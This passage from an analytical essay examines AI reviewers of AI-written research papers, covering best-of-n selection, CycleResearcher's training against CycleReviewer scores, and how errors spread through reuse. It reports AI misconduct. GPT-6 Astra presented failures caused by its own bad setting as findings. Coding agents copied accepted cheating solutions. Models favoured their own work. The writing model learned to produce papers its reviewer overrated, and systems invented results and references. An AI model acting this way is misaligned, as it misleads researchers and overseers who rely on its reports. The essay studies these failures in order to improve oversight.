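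A third measure is to keep a public record of the reviews. Agents4Science published its submissions with their human and AI reviews and scores, and posted public notices on papers whose references it couldn't find. ICLR also publishes its reviews. Chen and colleagues needed the public reviews to work out how many contradictions the AI reviewers had missed. Neither conference has tested whether reviewers or organisers decide more carefully when they know that others will read the record.

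## What happens when AI reviews steer further research

An author can ignore a mistaken comment from an AI reviewer. A mistaken score does more damage when a system acts on it automatically, because the error then affects work that the reviewer never saw. This can happen when a system keeps its highest-scoring papers, when a model learns to write papers that score well, or when later projects rely on results that the reviewer accepted.

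### Selection

Suppose an AI reviewer has a 70% chance of rejecting a particular unsound paper each time it is submitted. If a system submits the paper five times and the reviews are independent, the chance that it passes at least once is still 1 − 0.7⁵, or 83%.

Making the reviewer more consistent only partly solves this. A perfectly consistent reviewer might always pass the same 30% of unsound papers and always reject the others. Resubmitting a rejected paper would then be pointless, but the system could write five different unsound papers instead. The chance that at least one would pass would again be 83%. At The AI Scientist's 2024 price of under $15 a paper, all five would cost less than $75.

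Selection also favours any flaw that raises scores. Suppose a system writes twenty papers at a time and keeps the one with the highest score. Suppose also that 5% of the papers it writes report unusually good results because test data leaked into the training set. If a paper with leaked data always outscores the others, 64% of the papers the system keeps will have the leak (1 − 0.95²⁰).

Keeping the best-scored papers can still improve quality. In the table below, the papers' real quality and the reviewer's errors both follow normal distributions with a standard deviation of 1 point, and real quality averages 4 out of 10.

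| Papers written for each one kept | Average score of the paper kept | Its average real quality |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.0 | 4.0 |
| 10 | 6.2 | 5.1 |
| 100 | 7.5 | 5.8 |

The kept papers are better, but only by half as much as their scores suggest. In general, the fraction of the gain that is real is q² / (q² + e²), where q is the standard deviation of the papers' quality and e is the standard deviation of the reviewer's errors. If a system's papers are all about equally good, q is small and most of the apparent gain is error.

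### Training on review scores

Unlike selection, training on review scores changes the writing model, so whatever the reviewer overrates can become more common in all of the model's later papers.

Weng, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *CycleResearcher*, trained one openly available language model to write machine-learning papers and another, CycleReviewer, to score them. CycleReviewer had learned from the human reviews of about 4,200 ICLR 2024 submissions. It simulates several reviewers and averages their scores. The training loop worked like this:

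1. The writing model, CycleResearcher, received the reference list of a real paper and wrote three new papers from it.
2. CycleReviewer scored all three.
3. The program paired the highest-scoring paper with the lowest-scoring one.
4. Further training made CycleResearcher more likely to write the first and less likely to write the second.
5. The updated model wrote a new batch, and the process began again.

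The main part of the training objective compares how probable the model finds each paper. For a paper y written from references x, define:

r(y) = (β / |y|) · log π(y | x)

Here π(y | x) is the probability that the model would write the paper, |y| is its length and β is a constant. Dividing by the length stops long papers from counting for more. Training then minimises:

−log σ(r(winner) − r(loser) − γ)

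The function σ turns any number into one between 0 and 1, and γ is the margin by which the winner should lead. The only information about quality is which paper got the higher score, so a paper that wins by exaggerating has the same effect on the model as one that wins because it has a better experiment.

Weng and colleagues say openly that they had the model invent its results instead of running experiments, to speed up training. CycleReviewer still gave papers by the smallest version of the model an average soundness score of 2.71 out of 4, compared with 2.70 for real preprints.

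Training on the scores raised that version's average overall score from 5.12 to 5.36 out of 10, and the share of papers that CycleReviewer accepted from 30% to 35%. When the researchers generated up to 100 papers and kept the best-scored, the average rose further to 7.02, a gain about seven times as large.

### Whether people agreed with the gains

Three experts in language processing then rated papers by CycleResearcher, each the best of 100, and papers by the 2024 version of The AI Scientist. The table compares the experts' ratings with CycleReviewer's. The human rating for accepted papers comes from ICLR 2024's reviewers.

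| Papers | CycleReviewer's average | Human average |
|---|---|---|
| CycleResearcher, best of 100 | 7.02 | 4.8 |
| The AI Scientist | 4.31 | 3.6 |
| Accepted conference papers | 5.69 | 6.4 |

CycleReviewer put the selected papers 1.3 points above accepted conference papers, while people put them 1.6 points below.

The three experts rated The AI Scientist's papers only 0.7 points lower than CycleReviewer did, but rated the selected CycleResearcher papers 2.2 points lower. The experts may have been harsher than ICLR's reviewers, but that alone doesn't explain why the gap was three times as large for CycleResearcher, the system that CycleReviewer had helped to train and whose papers it had helped to select. Most likely, the training and selection favoured papers that CycleReviewer overrates. The samples were small, though, and the two columns don't always cover the same papers.

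The experts agreed with CycleReviewer that CycleResearcher's papers were better than The AI Scientist's. They didn't rate any unselected papers, or any that the model wrote before it was trained on review scores, so nobody knows whether they would have noticed the 0.24-point gain from training. Weng and colleagues also ran a check with an independent reward model, which guards against tricks that work on only one reviewer but not against errors that both models share.

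Some researchers use similar methods to train the reviewer. *Can AI Be a Good Peer Reviewer?*, a 2026 survey, describes a system called Remor that is trained with a reward for criticism, relevance and actionable suggestions, among other things. The survey presents this as a remedy for shallow reviews, and it may well be one, but a system can write critical, relevant reviews full of suggestions without detecting that a paper's results are invented.

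### Reuse

Errors also spread when researchers or AI agents treat accepted results as established. Imagine 100 submissions, 40 of them unsound, and a reviewer that passes half of the unsound papers and 80% of the sound ones:

| | Submitted | Accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Sound | 60 | 48 |
| Unsound | 40 | 20 |
| Total | 100 | 68 |

Of the 68 accepted papers, 20 (29%) are unsound. If a new project rests on five accepted results, the chance that all five are sound is (48/68)⁵, or about 18%. Without review, it would be 0.6⁵, or 8%. The reviewer more than doubles the chance that all five are sound, but the project will still probably rest on at least one unsound result.

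The calculation depends on several assumptions:

- **The rates are invented.** Real ones vary a lot between systems, as they did among the three coding agents that Zhang and colleagues tested.
- **The project needs all five results.** Most works that a paper cites are background, and an error in one of them may do no harm.
- **The five results are independent.** Results that share a dataset or a piece of code tend to be wrong together. That raises the chance that all five are sound, to 71% at most, but it also means that five results that agree are weaker confirmation than they seem.
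- **An unsound result is useless.** An unsound paper can still reach a true conclusion. If half of them do, and all the sound papers do, the chance that all five conclusions are true is 45%.
- **Nobody checks anything before using it.**

Errors can also build up over generations of papers. In a calculation with the same rates, each new paper rests on one accepted result from the previous generation and counts as unsound if that result was. The share of accepted papers that are sound falls from 71% in the first generation to 54% in the second and 43% in the third. This is a worst case, because a project that builds on a method that doesn't work will often fail, and the failure can expose the mistake unless the system drops the project without reporting it and tries another.

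How much it helps to check results before reusing them depends on the kind of check. Suppose that rerunning the original code and replicating a result independently each confirm 90% of sound results, but rerunning the code also confirms 80% of unsound ones, because it repeats most of their mistakes, while independent replication confirms only 20%.

| Check before reuse | Results that remain, out of 68 | Share that are sound | Chance that all five are sound |
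|---|---|---|---|
| None | 68 | 71% | 18% |
| Rerunning the code | 59 | 73% | 21% |
| One independent replication | 47 | 92% | 64% |
| Two independent replications | 40 | 98% | 90% |

The last row assumes that the two replications make unrelated mistakes. Two agents running on the same model might not.

AI has made the weaker check much easier. CORE-Bench tests whether a model can reproduce a published paper's results from its code and data. According to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, AI systems succeeded about 20% of the time in 2024 and had saturated the test fifteen months later. But in the table, this kind of check improves the odds by only three percentage points. A full replication helps far more, but it requires doing a second research project.

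### How an unsound result could become a premise

In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) gave leading models real tasks from the research group Epoch AI, including a pilot experiment on other language models. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra set the output length limit too low, and 22% of the runs produced no answer. It then reported these failures as a key finding about what the tested models could do, which could mislead later work.

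Epoch's staff caught the mistake because they were grading the work. If an AI reviewer had accepted the report, a later agent could have tried to explain why models fail on a fifth of such tasks. The agent could have worked carefully and still been explaining failures that came from a bad setting.

Agents seem to copy bad work that others have accepted. EconoTimes' *Harvard Job-Market Paper Finds AI Agents Copy Accepted Cheating Solutions at 94%* (2026) describes 17 preregistered experiments by Sumer Vaid with 20,111 agents running on six leading models. Among the coding agents, 94% copied a cheating solution after seeing one accepted. They kept doing so on new problems, and even after rejection.

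These agents were writing code, not papers, and copying a cheat is different from trusting a false result in good faith. But the experiments show that acceptance can spread a bad method among agents. A research agent that sees a leaky way of splitting data in an accepted paper might copy it.

### Does a higher score mean better science?

AI review scores also influence how people judge progress in AI scientist systems. In *Nature*, Yamada and colleagues plot the Automated Reviewer's scores for The AI Scientist's papers against the release date of the language model behind them, from GPT-4 to Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5. Papers from newer models score higher, and release date accounts for about half of the variation (R² = 0.517). The researchers conclude that better models produce better papers, and Sakana AI calls the trend "a clear scaling law".

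There are good reasons to believe the papers improved. The reviewer's leniency can't create the trend by itself, because adding two points to every score would leave the slope unchanged. The reviewer's decisions also agree with human ones more often than chance. And newer models write better code, so their experiments should fail less often.

In the same paper, scores also rose as the researchers let the system try more experiments per paper, with 30 papers at each of four experiment budgets. Better prose can't easily explain that rise if the writing model stayed the same. However, a larger budget also gives the system more chances to pick a lucky result, and the total rise was less than about one point out of 10.

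Better science may not explain the whole trend. Newer models also write more fluently, and AI reviewers can give a paper a higher score after a language model has merely reworded it. This bias grows with release date, so it affects the slope. The Automated Reviewer receives only the text, so it can't correct for the bias by examining the experiments. The plot also combines the template-based and template-free modes. If the older models mostly ran in the template-based mode and the newer ones in the template-free mode, part of the trend comes from a change in the system.

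The reported P value makes the trend look better supported than it is. The plot shows 13 combinations of model and mode, and an R² of 0.517 from 13 points would give a P value of about 0.006. Yamada and colleagues report one below 0.00001, so they probably counted each paper separately. Several papers by one model are good evidence about that model, but they don't add models to a trend across models. A P value of 0.006 would still be decent evidence of a trend in the scores.

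The trend therefore shows that newer models write papers that the Automated Reviewer scores higher. Some of that increase probably reflects better research, but the trend doesn't show how much. Human experts could settle this by rating old and new papers without knowing which is which, and auditors could compare the code. Meng and colleagues found a discouraging sign when they ran The AI Scientist on Gemini 3.1 Pro, a model newer than any in the plot. The code still didn't match the described method in most of the papers, although the tasks didn't suit the system. Nobody has run the same audit on the older models.

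Yamada and colleagues also used the Automated Reviewer to compare configurations of The AI Scientist, which means selecting among whole systems instead of papers. If a configuration is selected because its papers are easier to overrate, every paper it writes afterward will be easier to overrate too.

### Research inside AI companies

AI companies can build on a result before a conference accepts it, and AI now does a lot of their research. In September 2026, Anthropic estimated that its model Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development work in August, up from under 1% in February (Campbell, 2026, *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work*).

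People still oversaw the work that AI "led." The estimate relies on ratings by Anthropic's own models, so it is a case of AI judging AI work, and the true share could be higher or lower. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* presents the estimate alongside measures of how well people oversee the company's agents and how the company divides its computing power. Anthropic also plans to have outside evaluators monitor such measures from inside the company.

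Epoch AI's second round of tests, in November 2026, gives a reason to be cautious about letting models judge such work. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, found that none of six models met the standard Epoch expects of its employees, and that the models preferred their own output to better human work.

More capable models may not be less biased towards their own work. Tech Times' *When AI Grades AI* (2026) describes a study of 20 models by Jinming Yang and colleagues, in which more advanced models were no less biased and were sometimes more so. Even a small bias can change a decision. If a model adds half a point to the score of its own work, it will choose its own analysis, worth 5.8, over a person's, worth 6.2, and the next project will start from the weaker analysis.

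A company has some protection from flawed research that a journal lacks, because much of its research ends in something people can test, such as a program that has to run or a model that has to do better than the last one. An unsound idea about training should eventually produce a disappointing model. The protection is weaker for research without a clear test at the end, such as a study of whether a model is safe, and for results that look good because of a flaw in the test.

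Early evidence in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen, 2026) also suggests that AI isn't close to running the whole process alone. Neither Anthropic's 26% nor Epoch's result shows how often a company acts on an AI review that no person has checked. That rate would be a better guide to the risk than the share of work that AI leads.

### Invented references

An invented reference should be the easiest error to trace from one paper to another, because the cited work doesn't exist. The reference check at Agents4Science and Meng and colleagues' audit both found that AI systems produce such references.

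Those checks measured how often invented references appear in AI-written papers, but neither group checked whether later papers had copied those references. Most of the papers were experiments or rejected submissions that few people will ever cite. To measure whether invented references spread, a study would have to search later papers for the same non-existent works. Even then, a match wouldn't prove copying, because two language models can independently invent the same plausible title.

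Systems that take their citations from a database invent far fewer references, but they can still cite ones that other papers invented. If a database creates an entry for a work because a paper cites it, a search could return that entry even if the work doesn't exist.

A wrong citation to a real work may spread more easily than a citation to an invented one. Yamada and colleagues list inaccurate citations among The AI Scientist's common failures. Its workshop paper wrongly credited the LSTM to a real textbook, so anyone who looks up the book will find it, and may well copy the citation without checking who invented the network.

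The evidence is weaker still for unsound results. CycleResearcher shows that selection and training can raise an AI reviewer's scores well above human ones, and Vaid's experiments show that coding agents copy cheats that were accepted. Neither study traces a false finding from an AI-written paper, through an AI review, into later research. To do that, someone would have to take accepted papers that later failed an audit and check which projects relied on the failed result rather than just citing it.
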